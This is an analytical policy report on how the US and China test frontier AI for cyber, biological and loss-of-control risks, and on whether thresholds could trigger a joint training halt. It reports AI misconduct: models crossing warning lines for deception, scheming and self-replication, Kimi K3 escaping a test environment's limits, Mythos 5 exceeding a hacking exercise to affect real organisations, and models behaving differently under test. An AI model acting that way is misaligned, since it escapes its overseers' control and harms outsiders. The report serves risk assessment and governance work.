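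| CNCERT-CC | Emergency response centre under the CAC | Helped issue TC260's risk framework |

CAICT, CNCERT-CC and the ministry's research centre are state bodies, but none of the six has a legal mandate to test frontier models for these risks. The CAC can inspect AI services, but the compulsory tests it supervises are about content.

CnAISDA looks like the closest match to CAISI. The Carnegie Endowment calls it China's "self-described counterpart" to the safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. But its Chinese name means "research network", and a network of institutions has no authority of its own over developers.

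CNCERT-CC responds to cyber incidents. It could help a power company recover from an intrusion by an AI agent, but that work wouldn't identify beforehand which models were capable of one.

In July 2026 the industry ministry's research centre began recruiting companies and experts to build an AI safety benchmark, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The centre argued that existing frameworks could not meet complex safety needs and that industry needed a standard testing platform. The benchmark's six dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. None is specific to weapons, cyberattack or loss-of-control risks. Testers will combine automated attacks with human checks to look for invented facts, data leaks and jailbreaks.

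None of the six dimensions is named after weapons, cyberattack or loss of control. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. The compulsory content test also covers 31 risks in five categories, so the centre probably took its list from that standard. If so, the ministry is building a better way to measure risks that developers already have to test for.

Under Chinese standards, outside bodies would test and audit open models, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on agents that name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers are supposed to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

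### How a threat becomes a red line

The most detailed Chinese scheme for severe risks is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI first published in 2025 and revised in July 2026. In November, Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai added a companion for open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which adopts the revised framework's red and yellow lines. Both frameworks are voluntary.

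A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning at which a developer should strengthen its safety measures. The lines cover cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. Like CAISI's list, they do not cover nuclear or radiological weapons.

To get from a threat to a threshold, a developer considers four things:

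- The deployment environment: where people use the model and who supervises it.
- The threat source: who or what could cause the harm, including the model itself.
- The enabling capability: what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen. The developer looks above all for "bottleneck" abilities, without which the attack fails.
- Societal resilience: how well a society can withstand the harm and recover. The 2025 evaluations used only the other three.

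Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to shut down hospital networks with a model, and hospitals can cope with ten successful attacks. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers and blocks 90% of the attempts, 100 remain, and the hospitals can tolerate a success rate of up to 10%. If the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer block anyone, and the tolerable rate falls to 1%. Defenders can also use the weights, and if they strengthen the hospitals enough to cope with 20 successful attacks, the tolerable rate rises to 2%.

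Tse and colleagues also conclude, though without a formula like this, that a developer should set a lower threshold for an open-weight model. They think the developer should also test the strongest version that a well-resourced attacker could make from the weights. A skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for users who may not know how to remove them.

The weak point is how to combine the four considerations. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" instead of a separate test for each, and argue that the same ability can be acceptable in a resilient society but not in a fragile one. That is true, but anyone in the world can download the weights, so a developer in Beijing would have to decide whether to judge resilience by China's hospitals or by the worst-defended hospitals anywhere. Those choices could lead to very different thresholds.

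Loss of control gets less attention in the open-weight companion. Tse and colleagues keep the red lines for it but leave it out of their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that it belongs there. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. Open release could plausibly make the risk worse, because nobody can switch off every downloaded copy of a model that starts breaking into other systems, while a company can switch off a model running on its own servers.

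### What a developer should do in each zone

The lines divide models into three zones. The right-hand column shows how the advice changes when a developer wants to publish the weights.

| Zone | Frontier models in general | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Green: broadly acceptable | Release with standard measures | Publish the weights and documentation, and watch for reports of harm |
| Yellow: tolerable with safeguards | Get authorisation and add safeguards, such as checking who the customers are and filtering what they ask | Release in stages, or only to vetted users, or keep the model on the developer's servers while testing continues |
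| Red: unacceptable | Take extraordinary measures, such as restricting development and deployment | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

A model is green only if its risk stays acceptable even after someone removes its safeguards. A developer that discovers that a model it has already published belongs in the red zone cannot recall it and can only help others prepare, for instance by sharing warnings.

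Tse and colleagues therefore want most of the work done before release. They say the developer should attack its own model as an outsider would, by retraining it on harmful material or editing its weights, and auditors should have full access to the weights. Ordinary tests, in which someone only types questions, establish only the minimum harm the model can do and may miss much worse.

They also describe how fragile safeguards are. Researchers have found that retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples can restore dangerous knowledge that leading "unlearning" methods were meant to remove. Removing dangerous material from the training data works better, because an attacker cannot recover knowledge the model never learned. But the attacker can still give the model the missing documents while it runs.

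Developers should test a model again whenever they materially change its training data, later training stages, design, tools or release method. This list is more precise than the compulsory content standard, which does not define "important" updates.

A model that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit, one on the same level needs standardised tests, and one well below needs only light checks. The reasoning is that a weaker model adds little danger if criminals can already use a stronger one.

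This comparison could let dangerous models through. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. A developer that stayed that far behind might always qualify for the light checks, even though each new model would be about as capable as the most closely guarded American model of eight months earlier. Tse and colleagues partly anticipate this problem. They warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, and ask developers to review periodically whether the threshold should move.

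Z.ai had tried something like the yellow-zone approach three months earlier. On 14 August 2026, it warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It wanted the time to test and strengthen its controls. Vetted security partners tried the model first, then Z.ai widened access through its own servers and published the full weights last.

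This is good evidence that a Chinese company will delay a release over a severe risk even when no law requires it. However, Z.ai itself decided how long to wait and when the tests were complete. It also helped write the open-weight framework and competes partly by giving its models away, so it has an interest in where anyone draws the red zone.

### What Shanghai AI Laboratory found

Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes its test results in a companion series, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The first edition, in July 2025, covered seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between models. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before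 answering, crossed the yellow line for self-replication or for deception and scheming.

Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the laboratory's newest edition (February 2026), drops collusion and, more importantly, biological and chemical risks from the list. The laboratory may still test whether models help people make weapons, but its latest published results do not cover this danger, which both governments name first.

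An online summary, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, lists 13 models from China and the United States. For cyber offence, the laboratory built an agent that let each model plan an attack, use common hacking tools such as Nmap, which maps the machines on a network, and adjust its plan to what it found. The targets contained real, publicly known software flaws. The test, PACEbench, has four levels:

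- one machine with one flaw;
- several machines, only some of them vulnerable;
- an attack with several stages, in which one break-in leads to the next;
- a target behind a web application firewall, a commercial-grade filter that blocks suspicious traffic.

The summary gives scores for ten of the models, shown here as percentages:

| Model | One flaw | Several machines | Several stages | Firewall | Overall |
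|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (US) | 59 | 37 | 13 | 33 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.2 (US) | 41 | 37 | 7 | 33 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-max (China) | 35 | 26 | 13 | 0 | 19.0 |
| Doubao-seed-1.8 (China) | 35 | 26 | 7 | 0 | 17.0 |
| GLM-4.7 (China) | 41 | 21 | 7 | 0 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (US) | 47 | 16 | 7 | 0 | 16.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 (China) | 35 | 5 | 0 | 33 | 15.3 |
| Seed-OSS-36B (China) | 29 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
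| Kimi-K2 (China) | 24 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 |
| Grok 4 (US) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

Most models did far worse when they had to work out which of several machines was vulnerable. The laboratory identifies this reconnaissance as a major bottleneck, which makes it a natural place for a yellow line. A model that did as well with several machines as with one would have overcome an obstacle that currently protects its targets.

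The laboratory also concluded that no model got past the firewalls, but three models score 33% at that level in its own table. This discrepancy matters for the ranking. The overall scores match a weighting of 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% for the four levels, so the firewall result accounts for nearly half of MiniMax-M2.1's total, which would be about 9% without it.

No model completed a full attack with several stages, and the laboratory judged that the models had limited ability to attack on their own. By July 2026, a newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3, had completed one of ten attacks on the simulated company network that British and American testers used. The two tests differ too much to compare their scores directly, but officials who relied on the February results would have underestimated what Chinese models could do five months later.

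To test persuasion, the laboratory had models try to change people's opinions in conversation. They succeeded between 82% and 99% of the time, depending on the model. Any shift in the intended direction counted as success, so the figures don't measure how much opinions changed. In simulated votes, models succeeded in manipulating other AI agents in 65% to 94% of cases.

The summary has no scores for deception, uncontrolled AI research or self-replication, the three areas closest to loss of control. For uncontrolled research, the laboratory studied "mis-evolution", in which an agent goes wrong as it adds to its own memory and tools. The summary also does not place any model in a green, yellow or red zone, so a developer can't tell from it whether Claude Sonnet 4.5's hacking score of 33.5% is a reason to delay a release.

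Researchers at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences also released a set of frontier risk tests in February 2026 (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, *ForesightSafety Bench*, 2026).

Concordia AI's monitoring platform tracks risks over time by giving models a risk index in four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. An early account, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, reported that the highest index so far had risen within a year by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The GPT and Claude families stayed low in all four areas although they were among the most capable models, so the index apparently reflects safeguards as well as capability.

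By May 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating, according to headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. In August, Concordia AI announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a "key threshold". It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so a change of method may explain part of the increase. Crossing Concordia AI's threshold had no legal consequences for developers.

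### What companies promise and publish

In December 2024, CAICT's industry alliance collected safety commitments from 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models with deliberate attacks before release, but they did not agree on a score that a model had to reach. The agents pact of November 2026 also lacks a required score.

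Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, had gone further at the Seoul summit in May 2024 by promising to set thresholds for severe risks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (November 2025) compared companies' risk policies and listed a published framework for each of five American developers, but none for Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. The open-weight framework of November 2026 is therefore progress, although it consists of recommendations for developers in general.

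The best-known figure on disclosure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that only nine of 857 Chinese releases had a public risk assessment at launch. The count covered releases by ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun from 2021 to 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis counted a release as assessed only if the developer had published concrete safety results for that version. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, published by the Russian security site SecurityLab (2026), summarised the count in October.

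| Published safety results | Releases |
|---|---|
| By the day of launch | 9 |
| After launch | 16, with a median delay of 42 days |
| At any time | 31 |
| None found | 813 |

The figures do not quite add up. Nine and 16 make 25, not 31, and 31 and 813 leave 13 of the 857 releases unaccounted for. SemiAnalysis may have put uncertain cases in separate groups. The gap hardly affects the main finding, because even if all 13 had published results, about 95% of the releases would still have none.

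Most of the nine documents with "safety results" were not assessments of severe risks, because the term also includes tests of privacy, refusals and harmful answers. Only three covered abilities relevant to cyberattacks or biological risks, so at most three of the nine developers had published a test of such abilities by launch day. The document for GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment.

However, the total of 857 releases is misleading as a measure of frontier risk, because it averages about 95 per company and no company has made 95 frontier models. Many of the releases must be small or old models that nobody needs to test for help with biological weapons. A better measure would be the share of each company's strongest models that had such tests. The figure for reasoning models, 93% of which have no published results, is somewhat closer to that measure because those models are advancing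 fastest.

Some tests may exist but be unpublished. For example, companies that file a chatbot with the CAC must assess its content and give the results to the regulator, but they don't have to publish them. SecurityLab makes the same point about internal tests in general. The count covers only what outsiders can check, and by that measure the record is poor.

### Preparing rules, or testing without them?

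The laboratories may be preparing the rules that China will later make compulsory. Sheehan and Singer describe how TC260 drew on research laboratories, universities and companies when it wrote the 2025 framework. They think China hopes to avoid heavier regulation by relying on standards and evaluations, which it can revise quickly. Ideas already pass between TC260 and the laboratories. TC260 advised developers to exclude sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training, and Tse and colleagues now recommend data filtering as one of the strongest defences for open-weight models.

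Political interest has also grown. Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", and a senior foreign ministry official said in August that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation. If officials decide to require severe-risk tests, they could adopt PACEbench much as they adopted the content standard, and assign the testing to a laboratory that already knows how to do it.

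On a less hopeful reading, voluntary testing leaves most open-weight releases unexamined for severe risks, because developers choose whether and when to test and what to publish. State priorities also encourage speed. According to SecurityLab, the government wants the use of smart devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. SemiAnalysis concludes that Chinese safety policy restrains services already in use more than it slows frontier model releases. In August, Kimi K3 got around the limits of a test environment that belonged to Britain's AI Security Institute rather than a Chinese body.

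Defenders of open weights answer that outside examination can continue after release, with many more people taking part. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents because more restricted American models had been less useful for the work. This is an advantage over closed models. But researchers who discover a dangerous ability after release can only warn people about it, because the developer can no longer keep the weights private, as it could have done after a pre-release test.

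The pessimistic reading describes the present better, while the hopeful one is a forecast that may yet come true. The ministry's benchmark is the most recent sign of which tests the state wants to standardise. As of July 2026, a year after Shanghai AI Laboratory published its first severe-risk results, the benchmark's six dimensions still did not include weapons, cyberattack or loss of control. TC260 took about two years to go from its first pass marks for content to a national standard in force, and developers could publish hundreds more models before it does the same for severe risks.

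## Can these dangers be measured well enough to set a threshold?

American and Chinese officials have given no public numerical threshold for most of the severe risks. The difficulty of measuring these risks would be a weak excuse for cyberattack, where current tests can already support a rough threshold. It would be a better excuse for biological weapons, where a good test takes months and still leaves a wide range of possible answers. For loss of control, and for AI that speeds up AI research, testers do not yet agree on what to measure.

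### How long an attack can a model complete alone?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI models' hacking ability in two ways. The simpler way uses short, self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of each task as the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. It uses a model's successes and failures to calculate a "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

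Hours are a convenient unit for a threshold because officials can understand them and watch the figure rise. How fast it rises is less clear. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Even at the faster rate, going from 16 minutes to eight hours should take nearly two years. Anthropic's Mythos Preview arrived a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5 and solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. (Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its time, so the real jump was smaller than this comparison suggests.)

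The second way uses simulated company networks, or cyber ranges, like the one in the Kimi K3 tests. The model has to find its own way from machine to machine, recover from dead ends and keep track of what it has learned, which short tasks hardly test. AISI has published results for three such networks:

| Simulated network | What the model faces | A result from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network, 32 steps | Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 attempts |
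| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system, 7 steps | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | A hardened company network with no planted route in | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 attempts |

Zero Energy is the newest and hardest of these tests. AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on 1 December. The model starts on a machine with network access but no account, and must take control of the systems that hold a fictional company's research without being told how. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

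*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, whereas five months of work had gone into the network (Antipov, 2026, *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов*).

These results would support a threshold such as "takes over Zero Energy in more than half of its runs". Twelve successes in twelve attempts mean that the true success rate is very probably above 75%, so this result would not be a borderline case. But the threshold would cover a narrower ability than "can attack a hardened company". Zorz reports AISI's caveats that the network was small and had no real users, no cloud services, and no human or AI defenders who responded to alarms. It had automated protection, but AISI had turned off some of the security features in Windows. A mistake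 in the router's settings also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

A jump from no successes to all successes creates another problem, because a government that watched only Zero Energy would have had no warning between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Tests with several levels of difficulty are better at giving warning. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, another tester, gives results on FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Between the same two models, success rose from 14% to 63% on challenges labelled easy and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. The older model did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels seem to be a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

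All of these tests measure a model working alone. The invented power-grid rule at the start of this comparison was about people with no hacking experience, and measuring their progress requires a trial with human participants. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes one such trial, which the research organisation ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants, who had different levels of skill, attempted tasks such as exploiting an operating system, and half had AI tools.

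In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity level in the company's own framework, without waiting for a government threshold. It released the model, which it described as much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer can therefore already say that a model has crossed a threshold for hacking, but deciding what should happen next is harder.

### Trials with novices in a laboratory

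A model can contain a lot of biological knowledge and still be of little help to someone with no laboratory experience. To measure how much it helps, researchers run randomised trials, in which they assign novices by chance to work with or without it. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups can be attributed to the model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a working laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that stand in for a longer virology procedure. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology content. The assessors did not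 know which participants had access to the models.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did better at growing cells, by 69% to 55%, but the difference could have been due to chance. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

So few people finished that the result can't rule out that the models helped. It is consistent with anything from cutting a novice's chances to a quarter to multiplying them by 2.6. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with models also got further on average, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

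A government that wanted to stop any model that doubles a novice's chance of success would need a trial that could reliably tell 6.6% from 13.2%. Such a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions, so the larger trial would take up to 100,000 hours of laboratory work to test a single generation of models.

Tests on a computer are much faster but give different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology problems that need no laboratory. Those with models were 4.2 times as accurate. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where that comparison was possible. When Anthropic graded written plans in its trial of Claude Opus 4, the group with the model scored about 2.5 times as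 high as the group without it.

A threshold of "twice as good as without the model" would therefore be met on computer problems and written plans, but the laboratory trial could not show whether it was met there. The three trials used different models and tasks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The pattern still makes sense, because planning and troubleshooting are mostly reading and reasoning, which models do well, while growing cells also takes manual skill.

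The laboratory trial measures the danger most directly but takes the longest. It tested models from mid-2025, and the results came out in February 2026. Developers have released several generations since then, so the finding is weak evidence about a model released today. The trial also took eight weeks, nearly twice the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows for early access, so a regulator could hardly require one before every release. The regulator could instead test every model on computer-based problems and run a large laboratory trial perhaps once a year to check how far good scores carry over to laboratory work. The same design would work for chemistry, where CAISI's published benchmark tests only knowledge.

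### Why loss of control has no accepted score

A hacking test can show whether a model is able to evade people, but not whether it would try. The tendency to try may appear in one situation and not in the next thousand.

A test in Britain shows why counting bad behaviour is not enough to set a threshold. AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with its cyber safeguards off and internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is a rate of 21%, or between 11% and 35% after allowing for chance. The rate is alarming and fairly reliable for this one exercise, but AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests, and the same model could score 0% without it. No one knows how to convert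 this percentage into the chance of a catastrophe either.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intended), but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or just taught them to do well on those tests. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to notice a loss of control has not kept up with what models can do.

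When no test gives a score, developers support their risk ratings with written arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its rating of the risk from misaligned models on eight claims. One is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed. Another is that Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to prevent the catastrophic harm if such misalignment exists. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, one step up from "very low" in its previous report.

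Such words can stand for very different probabilities. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means that prevention fails 40% of the time, the chance of misalignment that nobody could stop from doing harm is 2%. A reader who takes the same words to mean 1% and 20% gets 0.2%. Both readings are fair, but only the first would exceed a 1% threshold.

In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers' safety claims, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident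 that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change. Even with these limits, the verdict is the best public evidence of what present methods can rule out, and it is discouraging for anyone who wants a threshold. Evaluators can say with some confidence that a model is too weak to do terrible harm, but once a model is strong enough, they have little basis for ruling that harm out.

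In an earlier review in March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but it isn't available to a regulator who has to decide before release.

### Speeding up AI research

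Neither government's original list of dangers included AI that improves AI, but TC260's latest framework and the SAFE AI Act draft both cover it. The worry is that research could speed up until nobody has time to check each new model before the next one is built.

Testers and developers proposed or used several measures in 2026:

- the length of software task that a model can complete alone, which METR's data show doubling about every four months since late 2024, by AISI's calculation;
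- an early-warning threshold for AI that automates research, which Anthropic sets for itself and revised in August;
- an outside estimate of how much faster a company's research moves because of AI, which METR attempted at Anthropic in October;
- a limit on how fast capabilities may grow, which the SAFE draft would let CAISI impose.

The length of software tasks is the easiest to measure, but it is a poor measure of the speed of research as a whole. If researchers spend 40% of their time programming and a model makes that part ten times faster, the programming in a 100-day project takes 4 days instead of 40. The other 60 days of thinking, meetings and waiting for experiments are unchanged, so the project takes 64 days and research is only about 1.6 times as fast.

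An overall estimate avoids this problem but needs a company's private data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company, but much of the evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors move faster, so outsiders cannot check the published conclusions.

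It is also hard to tell whether Anthropic's models have crossed its early-warning threshold. In the spring, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early-warning threshold by mid-July. An official would struggle to enforce that threshold if an expert evaluator with non-public data can conclude only that a crossing is plausible.

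Measurement is difficult partly because ordinary automation is hard to tell from self-improvement. Krystal Jackson addresses this problem in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Suppose two companies each truthfully report that AI writes 95% of their code. At the first, people decide which experiments to run. At the second, a model chooses the experiments for training its successor, which then does that job better. The reported figure is the same for both, even though only the second company has a loop that could accelerate by itself.

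The natural test for self-improvement is whether each new model arrives sooner than the last, but a company could also speed up by buying more chips. If the gap between models fell from twelve months to nine, an official would need to know how much computing power and how many staff went into each model to identify the cause. Companies are reluctant to share this information because it is commercially sensitive.

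### Problems that affect every test

Tests quickly become too easy to measure the best models. AISI's longest short-form hacking task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. The best models of spring 2026 solved almost all of those six every time, so AISI can no longer tell where their limits are. CAISI's July report gave a top score of 57% on ExploitBench, and OpenAI reported 100% for GPT-6 Astra in September, though perhaps with a different set-up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. A threshold needs a test that can measure abilities above it, so somebody has to keep building new tests as models improve.

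The result also depends on how much computing the testers allow. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower with different amounts of computing. Performance rose by a similar amount each time the computing grew by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off. AISI caps its short tasks at 2.5 million tokens to compare old and new models, but allows up to 100 million on the simulated networks.

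If a model succeeds at 30% of attack steps with 2.5 million tokens and gains ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in tokens, it succeeds at 46% with 100 million tokens, which is the threshold in the invented power-grid rule. The model passes easily with the smaller budget and is right at the threshold with the larger one, so the rule has to specify the budget. A developer that runs its own tests has a reason to keep the budget small, but a determined attacker doesn't.

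Trials with people have a similar problem. In the study that Zhang reports, models working alone often did better than novices using them, because the novices did not use the models to their full capability. An experienced user would probably have gained more. The model version also matters, since AISI got stronger hacking results from a later version of Mythos Preview than from the one it tested first.

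A test score also doesn't measure how much harm a model would do. Testing on a network without defenders makes a model look more dangerous than it would be against an alert company, while a tight token limit makes it look less dangerous. Even an accurate score leaves out the attackers and their targets, and the harm depends on both.

Finally, models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

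### Would a rough threshold with a safety margin do?

Other fields set limits without precise knowledge. To decide how much of a food additive people may safely eat each day, regulators commonly take the highest dose that did animals no harm and divide it by 100. They leave this margin because they do not know the exact dose that would make a person ill, and few people think this uncertainty makes the limit useless. On this view, the lack of perfect AI tests is a poor reason to have no thresholds.

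The argument is strongest for cyberattack, because there is a scale on which to set the margin. Suppose officials decide that a model is dangerous once it can complete a 40-hour attack alone, and they want twelve months' warning. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about sixfold in a year, so they should set the threshold at about seven hours. If they had relied on AISI's earlier estimate of eight months, they would have chosen 14 hours and got only seven months' warning. The method still gives some warning when the estimate is wrong, but officials would have to revise the threshold often because the time horizon, unlike an additive's potency, doubles every few months.

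AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 matched closed models from four to seven months earlier. Once a closed model crosses the threshold, defenders may have about that much warning before anyone can download a similar model.

For biological weapons, leaving a margin means taking precautions unless the developer can rule the danger out. Anthropic took this approach with Claude Opus 4. It is sensible when the precaution is a filter on a few dangerous subjects. If the precaution were a ban on release, the drawbacks would be much greater, because trials like that of Hong and colleagues leave so much uncertainty that almost any capable model would fall inside the margin.

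Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research is itself a safety margin. METR's finding is consistent with the margin working as intended, since the models may have crossed the threshold while the risk was still low. But the margin is useful only if someone can tell when a model has entered it.

The argument is weakest for loss of control, because there is no dose to divide by 100. The best substitute may be for a government to base the margin on ability, treating any model that is capable of escaping as if it might try to, whatever its scores on tests of good behaviour. This follows from METR's reasoning, which rested mostly on what the July models could not yet do. A hacking test would then measure the danger of loss of control as well as of hacking. If that test were Zero Energy, the two GPT-6 models would have been above the threshold since December.

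## Could either country's thresholds trigger a joint halt in training?

Not at present, if the halt depends on what a model can do. In a joint halt, the United States and China would both stop training their most advanced models once something they had agreed on beforehand took place. The argument that today's documents cannot support this has four steps:

1. Both governments must be able to recognise the event that starts the halt.
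2. To recognise it, they need a shared measure, a threshold on that measure, and a tester whose results both believe.
3. For the severe dangers that both countries name, neither country's documents supply all of these.
4. So the named dangers cannot yet serve as triggers.

The claim about the documents is correct. The NSA's threshold for hacking is classified, TC260's risk levels have no figures, and China's pass marks apply to chatbot content. But a halt may not need a measured threshold, and two rivals may be able to reach some agreements before they settle their definitions.

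### Halts that start without a capability test

A serious incident could start a halt before anyone had agreed on a test. If an AI agent blacked out a province, both governments would soon know about the blackout, but they might not know that an AI agent had caused it. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out that companies hold this information, and that some of this year's break-ins became known only because the companies reported them. If a model escapes inside its developer's own network, another country may see no sign of it.

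Some incidents also have little to do with how capable the newest models are. Wang Zhiyuan, writing on the Chinese site Huxiu, retells a CNN report about an American intelligence analyst who used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the intelligence report and stopped the planned boarding of the ship. This may be the closest an AI error has come to starting a fight between the two countries. A halt in training would not have prevented it, because the chatbot was already in use.

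A compute limit can be applied without judging how dangerous a model is. American and Chinese engineers can count arithmetic operations in the same way, so "no training run above 10^26 operations" would mean the same thing in both countries. Violations would be hard to detect, however. Satellite images can show a data centre and its cooling plant, but not whether the chips inside are training a model or running one for customers. A site with 100,000 H100 chips could reach the limit in about a month. If the operator used a tenth of the chips for a secret run and the rest for customers, the run would take almost ten months, and the site would appear to be operating normally throughout.

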